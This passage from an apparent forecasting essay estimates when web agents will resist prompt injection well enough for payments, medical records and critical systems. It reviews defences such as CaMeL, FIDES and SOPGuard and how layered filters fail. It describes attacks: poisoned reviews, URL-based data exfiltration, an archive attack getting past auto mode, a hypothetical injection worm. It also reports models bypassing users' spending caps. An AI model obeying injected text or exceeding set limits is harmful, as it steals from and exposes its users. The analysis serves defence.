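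In January 2004, Bill Gates predicted that spam would be solved within two years. Twenty years later, the security company Kaspersky still classed almost half of the world's email as spam. But Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of it, and few people would now avoid email because of spam. Filters that were on by default made spam tolerable without eliminating it. A missed spam message usually wastes only a few seconds, though, while a payment agent that let through 0.1% of attacks would be at ten times its stricter limit.

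Card fraud shows that a good default can greatly reduce one type of attack, but attackers may then switch to another. After Britain switched to cards with a chip and a PIN, losses from counterfeit cards fell by 95% over 20 years, according to Credit Connect's *Chip and PIN hits 20 year milestone*. Criminals moved to remote purchases and stole £215 million that way in the first half of 2025. Worldwide, card fraud fell by 0.2 cents in 2024, to 6.4 cents per $100, according to Nilson Report's *Darwinium Fights Cyber Fraud from Generative AI*.

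European rules have required a second identity check on many electronic payments since 2020. The European Banking Authority (2025) found that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require the check. Fraud stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments in 2024, though the total amount of fraud rose from €3.5 billion to €4.2 billion.

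Those checks do little when a criminal persuades the customer to make the payment. In the UK, losses from unauthorised payments fell by 5% in 2025, while losses from payments that victims were tricked into making rose by 19% to £576.4 million, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* (2026). The second kind of fraud is more relevant to agents, because a hijacked agent, like a deceived customer, already has permission to pay.

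Image recognition is the closest technical parallel and has the worst record. Researchers reported in 2013 that tiny changes to a picture could make a model misidentify it. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied nine defences from a leading conference and got past six of them completely and one partly. By 2024, the best model on a standard test of small pictures still misidentified about a quarter of the altered ones.

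That record may be too pessimistic for web agents. Attackers in the image tests could usually inspect the model's internals, which a thief normally can't do with a commercial agent. Companies also lost little money to altered pictures, so developers had less reason to pay for a defence.

### A rough base rate

Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, so it is just over four years old in December 2026. At that age, SQL injection had no default protection in common tools, and reports of it were still increasing.

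A simple way to turn past cases into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Here n is the number of cases and s is the number in which the event happened. The rule assumes that, before the first case, every probability from 0% to 100% was equally likely. Nobody has eliminated any of the three older flaws, so s = 0 and n = 3, and the rule gives a 20% chance that prompt injection will be eliminated.

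Three cases are too few to estimate the probability precisely. The 20% figure depends heavily on the starting assumption, and another standard assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives 12.5%. Even under Laplace's assumption, the 95% upper bound on the probability is 53%.

The choice of cases matters just as much. Adding the shorter-lived format string errors and counting them as eliminated would raise the estimate to 33%. Adding phishing, spam, card fraud and altered images to the original three would instead give 11%, because none of those has been eliminated. The cases also aren't independent, since SQL injection and cross-site scripting often affect the same websites and have persisted for similar reasons.

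The 20% estimate also has no deadline. By December 2026, the three flaws had existed for about 28, 27 and 54 years, a total of 109 years, and none had been eliminated. Treating each year as a separate case gives a probability of elimination of 1/111, or 0.9%, in the next year and about 3.5% by the end of 2030.

The answer changes completely if the event is defined as common tools having protection on by default. All three older flaws eventually reached that point, at least for some kinds of software, so Laplace's rule gives 80%. Default protection took about 7 years for SQL injection, more than 8½ for cross-site scripting, and 23 for memory errors. The end of 2030 will be a little over eight years after prompt injection got its name, and only one of the three older flaws had default protection by that age.

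| Event | Record of the older flaws | Estimate for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination, with no deadline | 0 of 3 | 20% |
| Elimination by the end of 2030 | 0 in 109 years | 3.5% |
| Default protection, with no deadline | 3 of 3 | 80% |
| Default protection by the end of 2030 | 1 of 3 at the same age | 40% |
| Default protection by the end of 2031 | 2 of 3 at the same age | 60% |

The jump from 40% to 60% in one year comes from a single case, so these estimates are coarse. Default protection also already exists, if the term is read loosely. According to Willison, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most plans for Claude Code, its coding agent, from 14 August 2026. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on.

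But auto mode relies on AI to judge what is dangerous, while a parameterised query blocks an attacker's command whatever it contains. Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got past auto mode 80% of the time. The attack used a malicious archive instead of planted instructions, so it wasn't a prompt injection in the usual sense, but the harm to the user would have been the same. If the event requires a default that keeps the attack success rate below 0.01% against a current adaptive attacker, the older flaws provide no base rate, because nobody measured the defences against them that way.

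## Defences that could bring the date forward

Agents have no equivalent of the parameterised query, so developers combine several partial defences. Some are meant to detect attacks, and others limit what the agent can do when an attack on the model succeeds.

### Training the model to ignore injected instructions

Training changes the model itself, so it adds no extra step when the agent runs. Anthropic places prompt injections in simulated web pages, has the model do tasks there, and rewards it for identifying the malicious instructions and refusing to follow them. Some of the injections sound official or urgent.

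Sonnet 5 has the best browser result for a model with no other protection. In Anthropic's September 2026 test, attacks on it succeeded in 0.28% of attempts and in two of the 110 environments. But Gray Swan's stronger coding attacker hijacked the same model far more often, because a model learns to resist attacks like those it was trained on.

Training a model to resist prompt injection adds no delay when the agent runs, but it can make the model reject legitimate instructions too. An agent that ignored every instruction on a page would fill in booking forms wrongly. Anthropic's injection results don't include a rate for such mistakes.

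### Filters on what the agent reads

When a filter flags a page or email as a likely injection, the product can warn the model or stop the task. Anthropic's filters look for hidden text, altered images and deceptive buttons.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it compared its original safeguards with an improved set. The original set cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved set cut it to 1.4%. For the older Sonnet 4.5, the original set cut the rate from 13.8% to 10.8%, and the improved set cut it to 1.9%. Sonnet 4.5 with the improved safeguards was much safer in this test than Opus 4.5 with none. However, the attacker combined techniques already known to work, and filters like these do best against techniques their developers have seen.

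Filters also miss attacks that contain no instruction, such as an invoice with a thief's account number, and they raise false alarms. Suppose a filter catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of safe tasks. If 1 task in 1,000 involves an attack, 100,000 tasks will produce 80 correct warnings and 999 false ones. A product that stopped the task at every warning would annoy its users, and one that asked them what to do would get them into the habit of clicking "continue".

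### Checks on what the agent does

A check on outgoing actions looks at what the agent is about to do and allows or blocks it. It can stop an attack that no filter recognised if the resulting action looks dangerous. Anthropic reports no browser results for auto mode's action check alone, so it's hard to tell how much the check contributed to auto mode's low attack success rates.

An AI judge that checks the agent's actions is least reliable on ordinary ones. A €430 payment to a hotel could be what the user wanted or theft, depending on whether the hotel is the right one, and the judge has to determine that from the same pages that fooled the agent.

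Fixed permissions avoid that judgement. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid login may give an agent access to a system without determining which actions it may take there. A company can instead issue credentials that cover only the current task. Hossen describes a study that submitted the same agent action with broad credentials and with task-limited ones. The model's decision was the same both times, and the credentials determined whether the action went ahead.

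Someone still has to translate the user's request into permissions. If the permissions are too narrow, an agent sent to book a hotel can't cancel a duplicate booking it finds. If they are too broad, an attacker can use the ones the task doesn't need.

### Asking the user

Asking for approval works only if the user notices the bad request, which is harder than it sounds because bad ones are so rare.

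Suppose 1 payment in 1,000 is attacked and 1% of those attacks reach the approval screen. Then 1 approval request in 100,000 is malicious. A person who approves 1,000 payments a year would see one malicious request per century, and an employee who approves 400 every working day would see about one a year. Nearly every request would be legitimate, so both would get used to approving them.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite studies from 2007 to 2010 that found that users don't reliably notice or act on security warnings, and that frequent permission requests make people less careful. Those studies predate web agents, but people probably still respond to warnings and permission requests in the same way.

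Sending users fewer permission requests would help. The University of Washington's Security and Privacy Research Lab lists a 2026 study in which Wu, Yang and colleagues examined how people decide what data an agent may use, then built a model to predict those decisions. Such a model could answer routine requests and leave unusual ones to the user. It would also need to judge rare malicious requests correctly, but past decisions contain few examples of them.

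### CaMeL: planning before reading

In the defences so far, the same model reads untrusted text and chooses what to do next. Simon Willison proposed separating these jobs in a design called the Dual LLM pattern. One model plans and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and a second, "quarantined" model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea into a system called CaMeL. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. For the Lisbon booking, the program might search for hotels, extract the price of each, pick one under €150, pay, and add the dates to the calendar. Ordinary software then runs the program line by line. When a line needs something from a page, the quarantined model extracts it.

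The software also records where each value came from and who may see it. Before every action, it checks those records against a security policy. If they conflict with the policy, it blocks the action or asks the user.

The poisoned review in the hotel example can no longer make the agent open the mailbox, because the program contains no such step and nothing on the page can add one. This guarantee holds however persuasive the review is. The review could still cause the quarantined model to return a false price, and the agent might then book the wrong hotel. The guarantee fails if the policy is wrong, and some information can leak through side effects such as how long a step takes.

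An agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for assistants that use tools for email, banking, travel and workplace chat. Without CaMeL, the same agent completed 84%. The protection also nearly tripled the amount of text used, which raises the cost of each task.

Those results probably overstate how well the design would work for web agents. AgentDojo gives the agent named tools, such as one for sending money, so a planner can write the whole program in advance. On an unfamiliar website, the planner doesn't know where the buttons are. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer screen by having the planner write branches for what it might find. The resulting agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could also alter the screen so that the agent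 took a wrong branch that the plan allowed.

### FIDES: tracking where information came from

Microsoft's FIDES lets the planner work step by step without needing a complete program at the start. The system, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), attaches two labels to every piece of data. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it.

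Labels combine by simple rules. Anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one email, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both:

{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

Before the agent acts, ordinary software checks two policies. An action with consequences can go ahead only if trusted data alone determined it. Information can be sent only if every recipient is on that information's list of permitted readers. A company can loosen the first policy for particular fields, for example by requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing untrusted text in its body.

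If these labels were applied naively, everything an agent decided after reading one web page would count as untrusted, leaving it unable to act. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. For example, the planner can forward three emails to a colleague with the instruction "send variable 1 to Ben", without reading them.

If the planner needs to know something about the contents, a quarantined model can answer in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, too little to hold an instruction. If the untrusted pages determine which of 40 hotels the agent books, they control log₂(40), or about 5.3 bits. That is enough for an attacker to win the booking but not to make the agent open a mailbox. A one-bit answer can still do damage, for example by falsely confirming that a supplier has delivered the goods.

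With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. Costa and colleagues found that without such policies, every design they tested, including FIDES, let practical attacks through. They prove that protected data won't flow directly to someone who shouldn't see it. An observer might still learn something from the order of the agent's actions, for instance if the agent contacts an oncology department only after reading certain records. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the user's message or the tool descriptions.

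With policy checks on for both agents, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1, an OpenAI model built for step-by-step reasoning. With the checks off for both, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks because it hides information from the planner. These results don't show how FIDES with the checks on compares with a basic agent with them off.

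Costa and colleagues explain that this approach is better suited to "data independent" tasks, which can be completed by one fixed series of actions whatever the data contain. Forwarding the three newest emails is an example. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is not data independent, because the agent has to read the list to know what to do. Much of what people want from a web agent is like the to-do request. If strangers can write to the list, the system has to refuse the task, ask the user, or accept some risk.

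### Meta's Rule of Two

CaMeL and FIDES require new software around the model. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule of thumb for designers who have neither. It considers three properties:

- The agent processes untrustworthy input.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

In any one session, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three capabilities: reading untrusted content, accessing private data or accounts, and taking actions that affect the outside world. A research agent that browses the open web and fills in forms should therefore use a fresh browser with no logins. A travel assistant that searches the web and holds the user's private details needs a person to confirm every booking or deposit. It should also open only web addresses from trusted sources, because an agent can leak data by writing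 it into an address and visiting it.

An agent can switch from one pair of properties to another partway through a task. For example, it might research on the open web and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens a company's internal files.

The rule limits the worst outcomes but does not guarantee accurate answers, and Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly. Meta gives no figures for how many tasks agents can complete under the rule. The payment agent has all three properties because it reads invoices from strangers, has access to the company's bank account and makes payments, so a person must approve each payment. The company can still use the agent, but it again relies on the employee who sees one malicious request a year.

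### Keeping websites apart

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) divides an agentic browser into four zones: the agent's conversation, the outside servers that run the model, the individual websites and the wider internet. The agent's conversation can collect information from all the websites.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner found this weakness in four of the seven browsers they tested. An attack that stole data worked on ChatGPT Atlas, and a successful injection could also steal data in the other three.

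The theft can run in either direction. Modern sites and browsers often prevent a framed page from exposing anything secret to the page around it. But a malicious advertisement in a frame can steal from the surrounding page, which Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider more worrying. When they told each agent to do what a page instructed, Atlas complied and the other three refused. Those three refused because of their models' training, not because of a barrier in the browser, so the separation between websites on those browsers is only as strong as the model's resistance to injection.

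The study also found that Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome could read passwords that the screen showed only as dots. Claude for Chrome could run its own code inside any page, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner caution users against this extension in particular. It does block the agent entirely from some sensitive sites, including banks, which is a crude but effective kind of isolation.

Several agents also carried information between sites through their chat history. A user might visit a phishing page that gives a false phone number for their bank, then ask the agent for the bank's number weeks later and receive the false one. This requires no injection, so a perfect injection filter wouldn't prevent it.

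A browser can't just forbid agents from crossing between sites, because agents often have to do so to complete a task, as Lee, Keum and colleagues note. In the Lisbon booking, for example, the agent must carry the dates from the travel site to the calendar. Google's Agent Origin Sets, used in Chrome, limit the agent to sites related to the task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner could not determine how Chrome selects these sites, or whether a malicious page could influence the selection.

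*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SOPGuard, a design based on information-flow tracking. SOPGuard labels everything the agent reads with the site it came from, and the label stays attached to whatever the agent produces from it. When the agent tries to write that information into a different site, the browser stops and asks the user.

Wang, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark with 50 combinations of source and destination, such as a page with payment details followed by a public comment form. The five existing agentic browsers they tested leaked data between sites, sometimes without any attack. The defence SOPGuard reduced the leaks to zero and slowed the browser by about 2% to 6%, with no statistically detectable drop in completed tasks.

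This is the best measured result for a defence built for web agents, but its guarantee doesn't cover an injection that acts within one site, such as a review on a travel site that changes a booking there, because nothing crosses a boundary between sites. SOPGuard also asks the user about legitimate transfers. The Lisbon user would have to approve copying the dates into the calendar, and after a few months of such requests may also approve a transfer to an attacker.

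### Why layers don't simply multiply

Anthropic describes auto mode's filters and action check as two layers that an attack would have to defeat separately. That is true, but Littlewood and Strigini's objection to assuming independence applies here too. If two layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

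Two defence layers that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1% + 9% × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their failures. That is 1% if the failures are independent, 2.8% at a correlation of 0.2, and 10%, the same as one layer alone, if both always miss the same attacks.

Anthropic's September results allow a rough check. The table shows Gray Swan's automated attackers' success rates without and with filters, and the second rate as a share of the first. The coding results are for the stronger attacker.

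| Model and setting | Without filters | With filters | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 90.93% | 18.21% | 20% |
| Fable 5.1, coding | 56.87% | 12.80% | 23% |
| Fable 5, coding | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39% |
| Sonnet 5, coding | 19.47% | 15.76% | 81% |
| Sonnet 5 without thinking, coding | 40.30% | 37.51% | 93% |
| Fable 5, computer use | 2.50% | 1.93% | 77% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.18% | 0.18% | 100% |

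In coding, the filters missed a fifth of the attacks that succeeded against Opus 5. If they missed the same share against Sonnet 5, they would cut its attack success rate from 19.47% to about 4%, but the measured rate with filters was four times as high. A likely explanation is that a well-trained model already resists the obvious attacks, so the ones that beat it are subtle attacks that filters also miss. The computer-use result for Opus 5 fits this explanation, although it rests on only five successful attacks in each condition.

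Layered defences are less effective against an attacker who can practise. Even if two layers are independent and 1% of attacks get past both, someone who tries 100 different attacks in private has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works.

Defences of different kinds are less likely to fail together. A lie that fools the agent may also fool an AI judge, but it can't change a list of approved payees that ordinary software enforces.

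### When one safeguard weakens another

Layers of defence can also interfere with each other. For example, Fable 5.1's hacking filter sends some requests to the older Opus 4.8, which lets the product respond without giving a possible criminal its strongest model for hacking, but Opus 4.8 is easier to hijack.

The overall attack success rate is then a weighted average:

s = q × s_old + (1 − q) × s_new

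where q is the share of requests that the older model answers. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, q was about 64% and s_new was zero, because every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. The overall rate of 56.87% therefore implies that attacks succeeded about 89% of the time when Opus 4.8 was answering. Further improvements to Fable 5.1 itself could not have lowered the result at all.

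The pattern was the same with the older attacker. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests and that attacks on it succeeded 9.77% of the time, while none succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. The one browser attack that got past auto mode in September, against Fable 5, also worked after a switch to Opus 4.8.

Switching models does not always do harm. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the older model answered 23% of Fable 5.1's requests, and attacks succeeded about equally often against both models, at 0.06% for the older model and 0.07% for Fable 5.1. The benchmark's fixed attacks rarely work on either model, so it takes a stronger attacker to show the difference between them.

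Coding tasks trigger the hacking filter far more often than hotel bookings do. In the browser test, Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of attempts. But an attacker controls some of the content the filter checks, and might be able to raise q by adding text about malware to a page. A developer could guard against this by giving the older model the newer one's training against injection, or by stopping the task when the filter is triggered, though stopping would mean abandoning some legitimate work. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

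### Uses that could qualify early

Some high-stakes uses can become safe enough before anyone solves prompt injection in general, because ordinary software can limit the exposure or the loss.

Reading is the easiest case, provided the agent can't do anything else. An agent that compares hotels in a browser with no logins can be misled, but it has little that an attacker could steal. A signed-in agent is much riskier even when its task only involves reading, as Hossen's experiment with a summary request showed. The limit has to be set in the agent's permissions, because the wording of the request doesn't restrict a hijacked agent. An agent that reads private records must also be unable to send information out, including through the web addresses it opens.

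Restricting an agent to approved sites lowers the exposure rate, but only if strangers can't write on those sites. A supplier portal where only the company's staff enter text may meet this condition, but a well-known travel site full of guest reviews does not. Websites made a similar mistake when they approved large outside domains under Content Security Policy.

Reversible actions lower the loss from a hijack. If a company could recover 95% of a $5,000 payment, the average loss would fall to $250. With attackers targeting 1 task in 10, the acceptable attack success rate would rise from 0.01% to 0.2%. Drafts, calendar entries and refundable bookings suit this approach. However, somebody has to notice the problem before the refund period ends, and hijacked agents often complete the user's task as if nothing had happened. A company could hold each payment for a day and compare it with its purchase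 records before releasing it.

Payments to existing suppliers could also qualify early. Software can take the account number from the company's own records and reject any other, so an injected invoice can't redirect the money. It might still trigger a payment that isn't due. Payments to new suppliers are much harder to secure, because the account number has to come from outside the company. Separating instructions from data can't establish whether that number is genuine, so the company needs a phone call or some other independent check.

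A refund can't undo a leak of private records, but a fixed list of recipients can help prevent one. A clinic could use FIDES-style labels to ensure that a test result goes only to the patient and the referring doctor, whatever the agent reads. Some work with medical records might therefore become safe enough for agents before open-ended shopping does, even though a leak does more lasting harm than a bad purchase.

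Agents need a general solution only when a stranger's text has to determine what they do. Examples include browsing the open web while signed in to everything, negotiating with unknown sellers, and managing an inbox without supervision. An email assistant of this kind can't work from a fixed list of senders and actions, because much of its job is deciding which strangers' requests deserve a response.

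## Combining the evidence into a date

Some uses of web agents could become safe years before others, so a forecaster needs to define a separate event for each kind of use and estimate a date for each event.

### Three events

Each event in the table sets a limit on the share of tasks in which attackers hijack the agent, so more attacks make the limit harder to meet even if the agent's defences stay the same. The last column uses the loss formula to convert each limit into an attack success rate, assuming attackers target 1 task in 10.

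| Use | What the agent does without asking a person | Most hijacks allowed | Highest attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible consumer tasks | Makes refundable bookings and edits drafts and calendars | 1 in 1,000 tasks | 1% |
| Payments and private data | Pays new suppliers up to $5,000, or handles medical records | 1 in 100,000 payment tasks; 1 in 200,000 tasks with records | 0.01%; 0.005% |
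| Systems whose failure could cause mass harm | Operates equipment such as a power grid, or has access to millions of people's accounts | 1 in 1 billion tasks | 0.000001% |

The limit for reversible tasks assumes a tolerable loss of five cents per task and an average loss of $50 per successful attack after refunds. If attackers target only 1 task in 1,000, an agent meets this limit even if every attack succeeds, so forecasting this event largely means forecasting how often attackers will target tasks. The limits for payments and records come from the earlier examples of the invoice-paying company and the clinic.

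To cover mass harm, the third event should require a cap on how many agents one attack can reach, as well as a limit per task. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* (Miessler, 2026) describes a hypothetical attacker who spends months or years listing email addresses, web forms and other places where AI systems read outside text, then releases an injection that spreads by itself. Since no practical test can show a failure rate of one in a billion, most of the evidence would have to come from simple software around the model that engineers can check.

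In all three cases, the agent must stay within its limit for 12 consecutive months. At least once a quarter, an outside tester with a fixed budget attacks the current version of the product, using the best tools then available. The 12 months continue when the model inside the product changes, because developers replace it every few months. The event happens at the end of the 12 months, so an agent must be within its limit by the end of 2027 for the event to happen by the end of 2028.

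Requiring a clean year, with four quarterly tests passed in a row, makes a big difference to the date. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each test has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of passing four in a row. If it starts again after each failure, it will take 16 months on average to complete a clean year. With a 70% chance per test, the chance of four passes is 24% and the average wait is about two years and eight months.

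### A probability for each year

The evidence on payments and private data supports three different expectations. The measured trend may continue, progress may be as slow as it was for older security flaws, or agents may never meet the limit. A forecaster can give each possibility a weight and add up the results:

F(y) = w₁ × F_trend(y) + w₂ × F_history(y) + w₃ × 0

The weights sum to 1. The last term is zero because the event has no chance of happening if agents never meet the limit.

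As an illustration, take weights of 0.3 for the trend, 0.5 for history and 0.2 for never. Suppose the trend implies a 70% chance by the end of 2028 and history implies 10%. The total is

0.3 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 26%

If the two figures rise to 90% and 25% by the end of 2031, the total is 39.5%.

These inputs are judgements, guided in part by the earlier evidence. The naive trend reached 0.01% in May 2027, and holding that level for a year would take until May 2028, so 70% leaves some room for delay. For the historical input, the older flaws implied about a 3.5% chance of eliminating prompt injection by the end of 2030 and a 40% chance of default protection. Meeting the payment limit should be easier than elimination and harder than default protection, so the table uses 20% for 2030.

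| By the end of | Trend | History | Combined | Chance in that year if it has not happened before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 2% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2028 | 70% | 10% | 26% | 24% |
| 2029 | 80% | 15% | 31.5% | 7% |
| 2030 | 86% | 20% | 35.8% | 6% |
| 2031 | 90% | 25% | 39.5% | 6% |

If the historical figure kept rising by five points a year and the trend figure levelled off at 95%, the combined probability would pass 50% during 2035. It could not exceed 80%, because 20% of the weight is on the possibility that agents never become secure enough.

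The two forecasts should be combined by averaging their probabilities, not their dates. The forecast from the trend has its median in 2028, and the forecast from history, at five points a year, has its median in 2036. Averaging those dates gives 2032, which is not especially likely under either forecast. An average of dates also cannot include "never".

The other two events need their own inputs. For reversible tasks, a forecaster might use weights of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.05. If the trend gives a 95% probability by the end of 2028 and history gives 40%, the total is 63%. On fixed tests, attacks on several models already succeed less than 1% of the time per attempt, although stronger attackers do much better. For mass harm, the trend might get no weight at all, because benchmark scores provide almost no evidence about a rate of one in a billion. If history gets a weight of 0.5 and gives a probability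 of 2%, the total is 1%.

The three forecasts also have to be consistent with each other. An agent secure enough to run a power grid should be secure enough to book a hotel, so the probability for reversible tasks should never be lower than the probability for tasks that could cause mass harm.

### Which input matters most

The next table keeps the trend and historical figures for payments and changes only the weights.

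| Weight on trend | Weight on history | Weight on never | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 26% | 39.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 38% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 14% | 26.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 28% | 44.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 24% | 34.5% |

The 2028 probability depends most on the weight given to the trend. Raising that weight from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the probability from 14% to 38%, whereas raising the weight on "never" from 0 to 0.4 lowers it only from 28% to 24%. The possibility that agents will never meet the limit has little effect on a two-year forecast because the historical record implies only a 10% chance that they will meet it by then. It matters more for 2031 and later.

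The probability that the trend implies matters almost as much as the weight it gets. With the original weights, raising that probability from 20% to 90% moves the 2028 total from 11% to 32%, while raising the historical figure from 2% to 25% moves it from 22% to 33.5%. A forecaster with limited time should therefore look for better evidence about the trend, especially a series of tests with a fixed attacker budget and up-to-date tools.

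The choice of limit can matter more than all of this. If the highest acceptable attack success rate is 1% instead of 0.01%, the rate has to halve about 6.6 fewer times (log₂ 100). Each halving took about 111 days in the earlier example that allowed for improving attackers, so the looser limit would bring the date forward by about two years.

### How new results should change the forecast

The last column of the yearly table is the hazard rate, the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened already:

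h(y) = (F(y) − F(y − 1)) / (1 − F(y − 1))

If the event hasn't happened before 2028, the chance that it happens that year is (26 − 2.5) / (100 − 2.5), or 24%. The equivalent chance for 2029 drops to 7%. Most of the trend's probability falls in 2028, so if that year passes without the event, the trend was probably a poor guide. Its weight then falls from 30% to 12%, while the weight on history rises to 61% and the weight on "never" rises to 27%.

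A forecaster doesn't have to wait until 2028 to adjust the weights. Suppose someone held the original weights in August 2026 and then read in September that Gray Swan's stronger attacker had hijacked Opus 5 in nine out of ten coding attempts. The forecaster judges that a setback this large had a 20% chance of appearing if the trend was a good guide, and a 60% chance under either alternative. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives

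0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

These add up to 0.48, and dividing each by that total gives new weights of 0.125, 0.625 and 0.25. The probability by the end of 2028 falls from 26% to 15%, and the hazard rate for 2028 falls from 24% to 13%.

The attacker had trained on the same coding scenarios, so the result may be only weak evidence about payments in a browser. That is a reason to bring the probabilities closer together. If the setback had a 40% chance of appearing under the trend instead of 20%, the 2028 figure would fall only to 21%.

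The same system card also reported that no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 browser environments with auto mode on. But Anthropic had developed those attacks against an older model, so a clean result was likely whichever expectation was right. The size of the update depends on how much likelier the result was under one expectation than under the others. If its chance was 90% under the trend and 80% otherwise, the 2028 probability rises from 15% to about 17%.

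A forecaster who first chose weights in December 2026, knowing about both results, has already used this evidence and should not apply it again.

### How better agents can raise the bar

The attack success rate that a user can accept falls as agents improve, although this analysis has used a constant limit so far. People give a better agent more valuable tasks, which raises the loss from a hijack. Valuable tasks also attract thieves, which raises the exposure rate.

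Suppose the payment agent starts with 1 task in 1,000 under attack and a loss of $5,000 per hijack, so that its limit is 1%. Attacks succeed 2% of the time, twice the limit. Over the next two years, the developer cuts that rate by 90%, to 0.2%. Meanwhile, exposure triples each year, as Google's count of malicious injections would if it kept growing at its recent pace, and the company starts to trust the agent with payments twice as large. The new limit is

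$0.05 / (0.009 × $10,000) ≈ 0.056%

The published attack success rate fell sharply, but the agent's expected loss per task rose from 10 cents to 18, which is 3.6 times its limit.

Some researchers have suggested that exposure was low because attackers had better options. *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll* (Jagielski, 2025) asked 22 researchers, mostly in machine learning security, about the worst outcome of prompt injection they expected in 2025. Javier Rando of ETH Zurich replied that other attacks would be more profitable for less effort, and Yiming Zhang of Carnegie Mellon expected that people would not give agents enough access for a hijack to do much harm. Both reasons become weaker as agents improve.

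The link can also make agents safer, because thieves will leave them alone if an attack costs more to find than it brings in. This is more likely when something outside the model limits each payment, since a cap that the agent can lift itself does little to deter thieves. According to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026), researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of the ten leading models they tested bypassed users' policies to lift spending caps.

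More use also exposes rarer failures. Jones and colleagues warn that a model can behave safely in a small trial but still produce dangerous output when it handles billions of requests. An agent that becomes popular because it passed its tests will face far more attempts than those tests included.

The simplest way to include these effects is to forecast hijacks per task or expected loss per task, instead of the attack success rate alone. If this change lowered the trend-based estimate for 2028 from 70% to 40%, the combined probability would fall from 26% to 17%.

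### Deployed, insured or permitted

Companies can release agents before they are secure enough. OpenAI had already released ChatGPT Atlas when it acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection attacks were likely to persist (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). In *Why Shopping Agents Are a Security and Payments Headache*, Yang describes a venture capitalist who asked Instinct, a popular consumer agent, to look up hotels on Booking.com. The agent also offered to fill in the booking form. *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports that a coalition of global banks warned in September 2026 that shopping agents could expose card details and might spread faster than consumer protections.

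Deployment can also come late. A bank might still require an employee to approve every payment several years after an agent meets the limit, because its other systems can't yet identify an agent or because it worries about the agent's own mistakes.

The date when agents become insured is even harder to interpret, because some may be insured by accident. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* covers a report on "silent" cover, where a policy neither includes nor excludes AI risks. The report is from AIUC, which certifies and insures AI agents. Under silent cover, an insurer could have to pay for a hijack that it never considered when it set the price. Some insurers, including CFC, are now adding explicit AI cover. Others can use a standard form from January 2026 that excludes certain harms caused by generative AI, such as property damage, from general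 liability policies.

The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers are narrowing their cover separately in each type of policy, so a customer could hold several policies and still not be fully protected. Even explicit cover shows only that the insurer thinks the premium is high enough. An insurer might cover an agent that loses 50 cents per task, ten times the payment company's tolerance, if customers would pay the premium.

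Whether a regulator permits agents depends on what it is trying to protect. It could allow risky agents on condition that banks refund every victim, which would protect customers without making the agents harder to hijack. It could also forbid a secure agent for other reasons, such as doubts about who is responsible when the agent buys the wrong thing. The date agents are permitted and the date they are secure therefore need separate resolution criteria.

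### The nearest public forecasts

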